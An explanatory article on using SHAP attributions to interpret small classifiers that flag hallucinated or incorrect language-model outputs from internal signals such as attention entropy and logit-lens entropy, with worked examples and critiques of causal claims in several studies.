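# Using SHAP to interpret monitors built on a language model's internal signals

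## What is a monitor built on model internals, and what does SHAP compute?

A large language model produces text in small pieces, computing millions of intermediate numbers for each one. Some of these numbers tend to differ between correct and incorrect answers. A common way to use this difference is to summarize the model's internal activity as a set of named statistics and train a small, ordinary classifier on them to flag bad outputs. Many researchers then apply SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs, to learn which statistics matter.

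The target model is the language model under observation. The monitor is a small classifier that takes a row of numbers from inside the target model and outputs a score for how likely the target model's text is to be faulty. SHAP produces an explanation of the monitor, which is a set of attributions that each measure how much one input contributed to the monitor's score. Whether these results also apply to the target model is a separate and harder question.

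### The parts of a transformer that monitors read

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the model Qwen2.5-7B and 42 in Gemma-2-9B. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it on, so that each token position carries a running total through the network. The name for this running total is the residual stream, and researchers usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for this way of looking at the architecture. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

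$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after the layer (also called the hidden state), $a^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention and $m^{\ell}$ the contribution of a feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across the current token and the tokens before it, then copies in a weighted average of information from those tokens. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, and researchers often describe it as a store of facts learned in training.

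After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each word-piece, or token, in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The logit lens is a trick that takes this final step early. It applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the stack:

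$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(x^{\ell})\big)$$

The result is a full set of next-token probabilities for layer $\ell$. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as the model's prediction at that layer, "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream". The method is reasonable because every layer adds to the same running total, but it doesn't always work. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave implausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the predictions look sensible, different layers may encode the same thing in different ways, and the output matrix only fits the last layer. So a number derived from the logit lens describes a projection of the layer's residual stream through the output matrix, and calling it "the model's uncertainty at layer 12" is an interpretation.

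### One response, from text to score

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, gave the model Falcon-7B the prompt "Tsar Peter I was born in". The model continued with the year 1984 and a degree in contemporary art history from a Croatian university. The sentence is fluent, and nothing in its style reveals the error. To check this response with a monitor, a researcher first runs the model on it and saves the attention weights and hidden states for every token and layer.

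The second step turns this mass of numbers into internal features, each by a hand-written formula. Attention entropy is among the most common. If a head puts a share $p_j$ of its attention on token $j$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

which is low when the head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads out. Over four tokens, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, and four equal weights give 1.39, the maximum. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, compute this for each head in each layer. A second feature is the hidden-state norm, the length of the vector $x^{\ell}$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, record it at every layer, on the theory that it grows steadily while a model is drawing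 evidence from a source document. A third is mid-layer prediction entropy: the same entropy formula, with the logit-lens probabilities $p^{\ell}$ in place of the attention weights.

These formulas yield one number per token, often per layer and per head as well, and responses differ in length, so the researcher has to pool the numbers. Wang and colleagues describe several options: take the mean or maximum over all tokens, use only the first or last token, or score each token (or short window of tokens) separately and flag the response if any part looks bad. The researcher also chooses how much to pool over heads and layers. Singh and colleagues keep the heads separate, and the result is a table in which each response, such as the sentence about Peter the Great, is one row, and the eighteen kinds of signal fill 491 to 2,135 columns, depending on the model.

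Singh and colleagues also depart from the standard design by feeding the finished text to a separate small model and recording that model's internals. This lets the monitor work on text from closed systems such as GPT-4, but it also means the features describe the small model as it processes a mistake, rather than the model that made the mistake.

Next, every row needs a label. Snyder and colleagues convert all text to lower case and count a response as a hallucination unless it contains the reference answer. The response here does not contain the reference answer, "Moscow", so the row gets the label "faulty". Other researchers use the word hallucination for other faults, so what a monitor learns to detect depends on which definition its labels follow. Singh and colleagues use it for an answer that does not match the source document, and *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination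 in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a wrong final answer after a chain of reasoning.

Training is the quick part. *Attention Dispersion* follows a typical recipe: standardise each feature (subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation) and fit a logistic regression, which computes

$$P(\text{faulty}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ are the features, $w_i$ are the coefficients learned in training, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds of a fault. The main alternative to logistic regression is boosted trees, and the best-known implementation is XGBoost. It builds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Trees can learn thresholds and combinations ("high attention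 entropy matters only if mid-layer entropy is also high"), which a logistic regression cannot do unless someone adds them as features.

The last step is to test the monitor on rows it has not seen. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the monitor scores a random faulty output above a random good one. Suppose two faulty outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The faulty output scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a monitor that gave every faulty output 0.51 and every good one 0.49 would have a perfect AUROC of 1. Snyder and colleagues' classifiers reached about 0.80 at best in 2023. In 2026, Yang and colleagues reported between 0.81 and 0.94 across three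 target models and four question-answering datasets, but the two studies' datasets and labels differ too much to compare the results directly.

### Why researchers choose named features

A researcher can also skip the hand-written formulas and train the classifier on the raw hidden state, which makes it a probe. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, trains one logistic regression for each layer's hidden state and one for each attention head's output. Probes of this kind work well. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.914 for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

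It is hard to explain what the probe has learned, because its weights apply to the coordinates of a vector, and those coordinates have no labels. SHAP will assign an attribution to coordinate 2,071 as it would to any other input, but a reader can't interpret that attribution without knowing what the coordinate represents. A feature called "attention entropy in layer 10" at least has a definition that a person can state. Wang and colleagues cite interpretability as one of their reasons for using internal states.

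A monitor built on named features need not be less accurate than one built on raw hidden states, even though the features discard most of the information in those states. Yang and colleagues use three logit-lens entropies per layer, 84 to 126 numbers in all. In their own comparison, these features beat SAPLMA, an established probe on raw hidden states, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama-3-8B on SQuAD 2.0, their AUROC was 0.92, against 0.70 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA scored higher only with Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, by 0.83 to 0.81.

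A feature's name can also suggest the wrong interpretation of its values. Singh and colleagues built their attention-entropy feature expecting faithful answers to spread attention broadly over the source and hallucinated ones to concentrate it on a few tokens. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* found the reverse on HaluEval-QA, a dataset of correct and deliberately falsified answers. Entropy in the first layer was higher for the hallucinated answers, and that feature alone separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.941. The two works compute entropy over different tokens and layers, so both could be right about their own feature, but a reader can't tell from the name "attention entropy" alone whether high values indicate a faithful or a hallucinated answer.

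### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows its central idea from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, lay out the translation. The players are the features, and the payoff is the monitor's output for one particular response. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Feature $i$ then has a marginal contribution to $S$, namely $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the change in output when feature $i$ joins. That change usually depends on who is already there. The Shapley value takes the average over all orders in which the features can arrive:

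$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, and the fraction is the share of the $M!$ possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

The attributions always add up. Their sum is the monitor's output for this response minus its average output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(F) - v(\varnothing)$$

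Game theorists call this efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, call it local accuracy. Many ways of splitting a total satisfy efficiency. The Shapley value is the only one that also gives equal credit to features with equal contributions (symmetry), gives no credit to a feature that never changes the output (the dummy property), and gives the sum of two games the sum of their separate attributions (additivity). Kumar and colleagues object to relying on this uniqueness because it depends on additivity, and they see no particular meaning in the sum of two games that would make additivity a natural requirement for an explanation.

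A monitor with two features, attention entropy and mid-layer prediction entropy, is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose each feature can be high or low, and all four combinations are equally common. The monitor outputs a fault probability of 0.10 if both are low, 0.20 if only attention entropy is high, 0.30 if only mid-layer entropy is high, and 0.80 if both are high. Its average output is 0.35. If both are high for the response about Peter the Great, the monitor outputs 0.80, which leaves a difference of 0.45 from the average to explain.

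Let attention entropy arrive first. Among all cases with high attention entropy the average output is (0.20 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.50, so this feature moves the score from 0.35 to 0.50 and earns 0.15. Mid-layer entropy then moves it from 0.50 to 0.80 and earns 0.30. Now reverse the order. High mid-layer entropy alone gives an average of (0.30 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.55, so it earns 0.20, and attention entropy gets the remaining 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives attention entropy 0.20 and mid-layer entropy 0.25, which add up to 0.45 as they should. The same calculation for all four kinds of response gives this table:

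| Attention entropy | Mid-layer entropy | Monitor's output | Attribution to attention entropy | Attribution to mid-layer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| high | low | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| low | high | 0.30 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| low | low | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

High attention entropy has a SHAP attribution of 0.20 in the first row and 0.10 in the second. The feature has the same value in both rows, but it affects this monitor's output more when mid-layer entropy is also high, and SHAP includes part of that joint effect in each feature's attribution.

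### Absent features and the background dataset

The calculation needs the monitor's output with one feature unknown, but a classifier needs a value for every feature. To leave out mid-layer entropy, SHAP keeps the response's own attention entropy, fills in mid-layer entropy values from other responses, runs the monitor on each resulting row and averages the outputs. The rows that supply the fill-in values are called the background dataset. The SHAP library's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 random rows.

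The choice of background rows changes the SHAP values, because SHAP explains the score relative to the monitor's average score on those rows. Suppose we explain the same response from the toy monitor using a background in which both entropies are always low, as might happen if a researcher kept only correct answers. The starting point drops from 0.35 to 0.10, attention entropy's contribution rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and mid-layer entropy's rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Both results are correct, but the first explains why this response scored higher than the average response, while the second explains why it scored higher than the average low-entropy response.

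The two features in the toy example are independent. When features are correlated, the attributions also depend on whether the fill-in values come from their overall distribution (interventional SHAP) or only from values that are likely given the features that are present (conditional SHAP). Both versions edit rows of numbers in the table and rerun the monitor on them. They don't change the target model's attention weights or have it write new text. A high attribution for attention entropy means that the monitor's score would change if that column held other numbers. It isn't evidence that the target model would have given Peter's birthplace correctly if its attention had been more focused.

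### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Two features can be ordered in only two ways. The 84 features that Yang and colleagues extract from Qwen2.5-7B have $2^{84}$ subsets, about 2 × 10²⁵, which is too many to evaluate. In practice, researchers use one of two algorithms.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, works with any classifier. It switches random subsets of features on and off, records the monitor's output for each subset and fits a linear model to the results by weighted least squares. The coefficients of that linear model estimate the Shapley values. A subset with $s$ of the $M$ features present gets the weight

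$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125, so the most informative subsets are those with very few features or nearly all of them. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, so the algorithm treats them as exact constraints to enforce efficiency. The answer would be exact if the algorithm ran every subset, but sampling adds noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that KernelSHAP by default fills in absent features from a fixed reference set, and so assumes that features are independent.

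TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree-based monitors to compute exact SHAP values quickly, and it works only on those monitors. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found a way to track all feature subsets at once down the branches of each tree. Running time then grows with the square of a tree's depth, whereas the running time of the direct calculation doubles with every added feature. They explained one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The values are exact in the sense that they have no sampling noise for a given monitor, but a second monitor trained on slightly different data can have different exact values.

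Two defaults in the SHAP library are easy to miss. TreeSHAP computes the interventional version only if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise, it estimates the effect of an absent feature from the number of training rows that went down each branch, which is a different quantity. The library also explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds but scikit-learn random forests in probabilities. An attribution of 0.3 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.57 but one of 0.90 only to 0.92, so a reader can't compare bar lengths between monitors without checking their units.

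Computing SHAP values for a logistic regression requires no special algorithm. Lundberg and Lee show that if features are independent, the attribution of feature $i$ in log-odds is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. On standardised features, ranking by SHAP is nearly the same as ranking by coefficient size, so SHAP is useful mainly for tree models.

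### Reading a summary plot and a ranking

A SHAP analysis yields one attribution per feature per response. Papers usually show these in one of two ways, one of which is the summary plot. It gives each feature a horizontal line and each response a dot on that line. A dot's horizontal position shows the attribution. A dot on the right means the feature pushed the monitor towards "faulty", and a dot on the left means it pushed the monitor away from "faulty". Colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high, and dots pile up where many responses have similar attributions. If the attention-entropy line has red dots on the right and blue dots on the left, high attention entropy pushes the monitor towards "faulty".

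The other form is a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values. Each bar shows the average size of a feature's attributions over all responses, ignoring their signs. In the table above, mid-layer entropy averages (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.20 and attention entropy averages 0.15, so mid-layer entropy ranks first. Most claims that a feature is "the most important" rest on a ranking like this one.

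A bar chart of averages doesn't distinguish a feature that contributes 0.1 to every response from one that contributes 1.0 to every tenth response and nothing to the rest, because both bars have the same length. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of human mortality in which many medical test results had low average importance but dominated the prediction for a few individuals. A monitor for rare errors may well contain features like these, and a bar chart will put them near the bottom.

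Papers on monitors also use "importance" for measures older than SHAP. A coefficient is the change in a logistic regression's log-odds when a feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Gain importance is the total reduction in training error, or in a similar measure of impurity, from all the splits a set of trees makes on a feature. Permutation importance is the rise in the monitor's error from shuffling one feature's values among the test rows. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) selects important attention heads by their coefficients in a regression that forces most coefficients to zero, and considers mean absolute SHAP as an alternative.

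These measures can disagree about the same monitor. Lundberg and colleagues (2018) built two small trees that predict a disease score from fever and cough. The second tree was the first with an extra effect of cough added, yet gain importance for cough went down. Mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance both correctly ranked cough above fever in the second tree. But permutation importance depends on the true labels, while SHAP depends only on the monitor's output. If a monitor is trained on randomly shuffled labels, its permutation importances on fresh data will be close to zero, because its accuracy is already at chance. SHAP will still produce a complete ranking, with one feature clearly first.

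## What have researchers concluded about language models from these attributions?

A SHAP ranking describes a monitor, but researchers who publish one often also draw conclusions about the language model. If attention entropy ranks first, the weakest conclusion is that the monitor relies on it. A stronger conclusion is that responses with high attention entropy, meaning scattered attention, contain errors more often. The strongest is that scattered attention causes the errors.

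These claims need different evidence. SHAP directly supports the claim about reliance. The claim about association concerns responses and their labels, so a researcher can test it without SHAP by checking how well attention entropy alone separates faulty responses from good ones. The causal claim concerns the target model's computation, so a researcher has to test it by changing the model's attention and seeing whether the text improves.

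It is risky to infer even an association between a feature and the outcome from a model's reliance on that feature. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated data from linear formulas, so they knew each feature's true effect on the outcome. They trained models on the data and explained them with SHAP and with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. The attributions often had the wrong sign, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, and they agreed less with the true effects as the number of features grew. One reason is that SHAP measures the effect of a feature differing from its average. A feature that raises the risk of a fault can therefore get a negative attribution in a response where its value is below average. A coloured summary plot helps readers avoid this particular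 mistake because it shows each feature's value along with its attribution.

The same researchers reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. Work on language-model monitors includes similar inferences, and the work on a monitor called TPA is an especially clear example.

### TPA: seven sources and 18 parts of speech

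Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced this monitor in *SPAD* and renamed it TPA, for token probability attribution, in a later version. It detects hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt for the model to use. A hallucination here is content that the retrieved text does not support. An earlier detector, ReDeEP, treats hallucinations as a conflict between the retrieved text and the facts stored in the model's feed-forward networks. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether other parts of the model matter too.

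Their method starts from a logit-lens reading. They take the token that the model actually produced and compute its probability $P(y)$ after every attention step and every feed-forward step. Each step gets credit for the change:

$$P(y) = P_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(\Delta P^{\ell}_{\text{att}} + \Delta P^{\ell}_{\text{ffn}}\big) + \Delta P_{\text{LN}}$$

Suppose a model with one layer gives a token a probability of 0.01 at the initial embedding, 0.06 after attention, 0.20 after the feed-forward network and 0.30 at the output. The attribution is then 0.01 for the embedding, 0.05 for attention, 0.14 for the feed-forward network and 0.10 for the final LayerNorm, the normalisation step just before the output matrix. These parts always add up to the token's final probability because the intermediate probabilities cancel.

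Lu and colleagues then divide the attention part among four sources the model could attend to: the user's query, the retrieved text, the earlier part of the response and the current token. They first split each layer's change among its heads, in proportion to the exponential of each head's contribution to the token's score. They then split each head's share according to where its attention weights fall. The exponential keeps the arithmetic stable, but it also makes every weight positive, so a head that lowered the token's score still receives a share of any gain.

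This gives seven numbers per token, one for each source. Heavy use of the feed-forward networks is normal for words such as "the" and "of", but more suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore label every word with one of 18 parts of speech and average each source's contribution within each part of speech, which gives 126 features. For example, RAG_NOUN is the average contribution of the retrieved text to nouns, and LN_NUM is that of the final LayerNorm to numerals. If a response contains no numerals, all seven of its numeral features are zero.

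The monitor is an ensemble of five XGBoost classifiers, each trained on a different 85% of the training rows, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Most of the labels come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and data descriptions that people checked for hallucinations. For Qwen3-8B, a newer target model, the researchers generated new responses and used Claude Opus 4.6 to label them. Claude's labels matched the human labels on 82% of 450 responses, so the labels for Qwen3-8B are probably noisier than the rest.

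The table compares TPA with NoVo, a detector that uses the norms of selected attention heads as votes. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are faulty with the share of faulty responses that the monitor flags.

| Target model | TPA, AUROC | NoVo, AUROC | TPA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.787 | 0.761 | 0.724 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.798 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.784 |
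| Mistral-7B | 0.910 | 0.842 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.601 |

TPA is a good detector by these figures, and the grammatical step helps. A simpler version without that step used only seven features, each the average for one source over the whole response. It had an F1 of 0.706 on Llama2-7B and 0.751 on Llama2-13B. TPA therefore keeps most of its performance without grammar, but the full version did better on every target model in that comparison.

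Lu and colleagues also removed the sources one at a time. Dropping the retrieved-text or feed-forward features consistently made the monitor worse; in one case on Llama2-7B, F1 fell by 3.01%. Dropping the LayerNorm features lowered F1 by 5.83% on Llama3-8B, far more than the variation between random seeds. In several other cases, removing a source raised F1 slightly, as with the current-token features on Mistral-7B. They kept all seven sources so that they could use one design for every target model. This ablation removes columns from the monitor's table and doesn't change the target model, so the 5.83% drop measures how useful the LayerNorm features are for detection.

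### From TPA's SHAP plots to the target models

Lu and colleagues ran SHAP on the monitors for Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and the two Llama2 models, and plotted the ten highest-ranked features for each. They drew three conclusions.

One conclusion is that a detector needs all seven sources. LN_NUM ranks high for Llama2-7B, and QUERY_NOUN, the contribution of the user's query to nouns, ranks high for Mistral-7B. Neither is part of the supposed conflict between stored facts and retrieved text. The researchers write that such findings "confirm that accurate hallucination detection requires a complete decomposition of the generative process". But a high rank for LN_NUM only shows that a monitor given that column used it. A monitor without it might do just as well with other columns. The ablation is a better test of what the monitor needs, and it showed that some sources could be dropped for some target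 models.

The authors also conclude that "different architectures ground information via distinct syntactic structures". RAG_NOUN dominates for Llama2 and Mistral-7B, while the top feature for Llama3-8B is RAG_ADP, the contribution of retrieved text to adpositions (words such as "in" and "from"). Their conclusion is about how the target models use documents, but the plots support only the narrower claim that the monitors for these models put most weight on different features. The Llama3-8B monitor was also trained differently. RAGTruth has no training split for that model, so the authors used 20-fold cross-validation, training on 19 parts of the data and testing on the remaining one, in rotation.

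High values of LN_NUM push the monitor towards "hallucination" for Llama2-7B but away from it for Llama2-13B. The authors infer that "larger models may use LayerNorm differently to regulate output distributions". This wording is tentative, but it moves from one of the monitor's input features to a component of the language model, and from two models to larger models in general.

The reversal could have other causes. The two monitors learned from different responses, since each target model wrote its own. LN_NUM is also zero whenever a response contains no numerals, so it partly indicates whether numerals are present. If numerals tend to appear in the smaller model's faulty responses and in the larger model's good ones, the direction could flip even if both models use LayerNorm the same way. The SHAP plots can't rule this out. Comparing only responses that contain numerals would be a simple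 first check.

The first version of the paper contains stronger language. According to its introduction, a high contribution from retrieved text to nouns "correlates with factualness", which is a claim about association. The caption to the SHAP plot behind that sentence contains a causal claim, that "low retrieval contribution for Nouns drives hallucinations". The plot does not justify this claim. Supporting it would require increasing the influence of the retrieved text on nouns and showing that hallucinations became rarer. The paper does list intervening on abnormal feed-forward or LayerNorm reliance as future work.

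### Which heads and layers carry the signal

Researchers also use attributions to say where in a network the signs of an error appear. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, gave their monitor one feature per attention head, 448 of them for Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 for Qwen3-32B. The feature measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

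$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

This comes to 0.06 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and to 0.75 for four equal weights. The monitor averages the result over the answer's tokens and passes it to a logistic regression fitted so that many coefficients are zero. The labels record whether the answer matches the reference, so the monitor predicts correctness rather than faithfulness to a document. Its average AUROC was 0.867 on the datasets it was trained on and about 0.74 on others. A probe on raw hidden states matched it on the training datasets but fell to 0.62 on the others.

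Ostmeier and colleagues conclude from SHAP and a layer ablation that the middle layers carry the most signal. In the SHAP analysis, they averaged the positions of the layers with above-average attributions, on a scale from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The means run from 0.33, for Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, to 0.57, for Qwen3-8B on the medical dataset MedMCQA. This is weak evidence that the high-attribution layers cluster in the middle, because their mean position would also be about 0.5 if they were spread evenly through the network or included only the first and last few layers.

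The layer ablation doesn't settle the matter either, because none of its monitors used the middle layers without the later ones. It began with the last layer and added five layers at a time, moving towards the first. AUROC rose over the first few additions and levelled off well before every layer was included, so the last layer alone is not enough.

They also compared the trained monitor with a plain average of the feature over all heads, which needs no training. On datasets the monitor had not seen, the two scored within 0.001 AUROC of each other. The weights the monitor had learned for individual heads, which SHAP explains here, therefore added nothing measurable outside the training data. A head's high attribution may owe a good deal to the dataset, which limits what any ranking of heads can show about the target model.

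The authors mostly claim an association, as in their title. To explain it, they theorize that scattered attention patterns are more sensitive to small changes in the scores behind them, so training should tend to disrupt these patterns, and a scattered pattern may be a sign that the model never learned the material well. In their limitations, they call this connection "a motivation for the feature" and say they did not measure the gradients that reach each head in training.

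Yang and colleagues asked a similar question about depth without using SHAP. They measured how well the logit-lens entropy of the residual stream at each individual layer separated good answers from hallucinated ones. The table gives the best layer in each case, counting from zero.

| Target model | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 21 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
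| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 10 | 11 | 31 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 |

In Gemma-2-9B, changing the dataset moves the best layer from almost the first to almost the last. These features differ from the attention features that Ostmeier and colleagues used, so both sets of results can be right. But the table is evidence against treating "the layer where hallucinations show up" as a fixed property of a model. Even the best single layer was sometimes a poor detector, with an AUROC of only 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval.

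Yang and colleagues also tested whether attention or the feed-forward networks contributed more. They added the entropies of one or the other to the residual-stream entropies and compared the gains. They say the result depends on architecture, with attention more useful in Gemma-2 and the feed-forward networks more useful in Llama-3. Their Gemma-2 results fit this on all four datasets. For Llama-3, attention gave the larger gain on HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, and the feed-forward networks did on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, so the result for that model also depends on the dataset.

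The researchers word their claims more carefully than most. They call entropy a "diagnostic correlate" of errors, describe their claim as "empirical and diagnostic", and present the best-layer analysis only as description. They connect the layer differences to how models combine context with stored knowledge, saying the pattern is consistent with earlier mechanistic work. All of these claims are about association, which the single-layer AUROCs measure directly.

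### A causal claim without SHAP

Causal language also appears in studies that use no attribution method. Wang and colleagues' HaluProbe framework divides a model's processing into three stages. They call attention "understanding", the feed-forward computation "query" and the production of next-token scores "generation". They extract eight features from these stages, including attention entropy and the lookback ratio, which is the share of attention that goes to earlier tokens. They compare hallucinated and factual outputs one feature at a time and train classifiers on single features.

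The lookback ratio worked well on Llama-2-7B, where a classifier using it labelled 75% of examples correctly on HaluEval and 83% on CNNDM, a news summarisation dataset. Attention entropy was higher on average in hallucinated outputs on both datasets, and the authors call dispersed attention "a hallmark of hallucinations". But a classifier using only attention entropy was right just 60% of the time on HaluEval and 61% on CNNDM. Average entropy can differ between hallucinated and accurate outputs even when the two groups overlap too much for entropy to be a reliable guide to any one response.

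The associations also transferred poorly between datasets. For Llama-2-7B, a lookback-ratio classifier trained on CNNDM was right 54% of the time on HaluEval, and one trained on HaluEval was right 57% of the time on CNNDM. The published transfer results for the other target model, Vicuna-7B, are identical in every cell and don't match Vicuna-7B's scores elsewhere in the paper, so they look like a copying error.

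In their abstract, Wang and colleagues promise an understanding of "why the hallucinated content is generated". That is a causal claim, but their comparisons support an association at most. When they gave the model a retrieved passage containing the answer, attention entropy rose in the correct responses. High entropy therefore accompanies hallucination in one experiment and helpful evidence in another. They explain the first as scattered attention and the second as attention to a richer set of sources. Both explanations are possible, but the entropy values don't distinguish between them. Adding a passage also lengthens the prompt, which raises the maximum possible entropy.

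### Testing heads that SHAP picked out

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) went further and changed the target model. They studied three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, on Java completion tasks such as filling in a name, a text string or the end of a line.

To build the monitor's features, the researchers treat each head's attention weights as a small image, compress the image with a vision model, and group the results for each head into clusters of similar patterns. Each feature is the cluster that one head's pattern falls into, which gives 720 features for the smallest model and 1,920 for the largest. The monitor uses CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that handles categories directly, to predict whether the completion is correct.

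Half of the samples were correct completions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. CatBoost reached between 55% and 60% for names and text strings, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. The SHAP values were concentrated in a few heads, which differed between tasks. They were more concentrated in larger models, which the authors take as "hinting that heads get more specialized as models increase in size". Part of the effect could come from CatBoost, because a tree-based classifier ignores any feature it never splits on, and the largest model provides more than twice as many features as the smallest.

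Katzy and colleagues then used the SHAP values to choose heads and set those heads' contributions to zero while the model was running. They compared heads with the most positive attributions (associated with correct completions), heads with the most negative attributions, heads with attributions near zero, and a random selection. Each test used 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

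Removing a small number of heads with extreme attributions improved the results. The largest improvement was a net gain of 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. Removing more of these heads suddenly made every correct prediction wrong. For the smallest model on line endings, this happened after removing 400 heads with positive attributions or 200 with negative ones. Removing random heads or heads with attributions near zero caused a gradual decline instead.

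This is causal evidence that supports using SHAP to find heads that affect the output. However, removing a few heads helped whether their attributions were positive or negative. If a positive attribution marked a head that helps the model get the answer right, removing even a few such heads should have hurt. The size of an attribution was informative about the effect of removing heads, but its sign was not. The authors suggest that several circuits compete inside the model and that removing a few heads resolves the competition, but they say this needs more research.

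The intervention also tests more than the feature, because setting a head to zero removes everything the head contributes, whatever its attention pattern. The experiment can show that a head matters for line endings, but not that a particular attention pattern caused the errors. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not reveal detailed mechanisms".

### When describing the monitor is enough

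SHAP is still useful for its original purpose, which here is to explain why a monitor flagged a response. Lu and colleagues show an example in which high LayerNorm contributions to numerals push one response's score towards "hallucination". This can be a correct account of the score even if LayerNorm had nothing to do with the error. The attributions also help with debugging, because a developer who suspects that the monitor is just responding to the presence of numbers can use them to see which columns to check.

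SHAP values can also help developers reduce the computation a monitor needs. Computing TPA's features takes about 20 seconds per response on the hardware used in the paper. SHAP values can indicate which features the monitor hardly uses, and the developer can retrain without them and measure any loss in performance.

A feature that reliably accompanies errors helps a monitor detect them even if it plays no part in causing them. The association does need to hold on new data, which developers can check directly with held-out tests.

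Attributions can also suggest what to investigate next. Ragodos and colleagues are otherwise sceptical of drawing conclusions about data from SHAP, but they recommend using it to propose hypotheses that a researcher then tests by other means. Katzy and colleagues used SHAP this way to narrow up to 1,920 heads to a short list for an experiment. The results contradicted the simplest interpretation of that list.

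## What do attributions mean when internal features are correlated?

Features computed from a transformer rarely vary independently, unlike the two in the earlier worked example of Shapley values. When two features rise and fall together, the data don't determine which one should get credit for a prediction, so every version of SHAP has to rely on an assumption. Different assumptions can produce different feature rankings for the same monitor.

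### Why internal features move together

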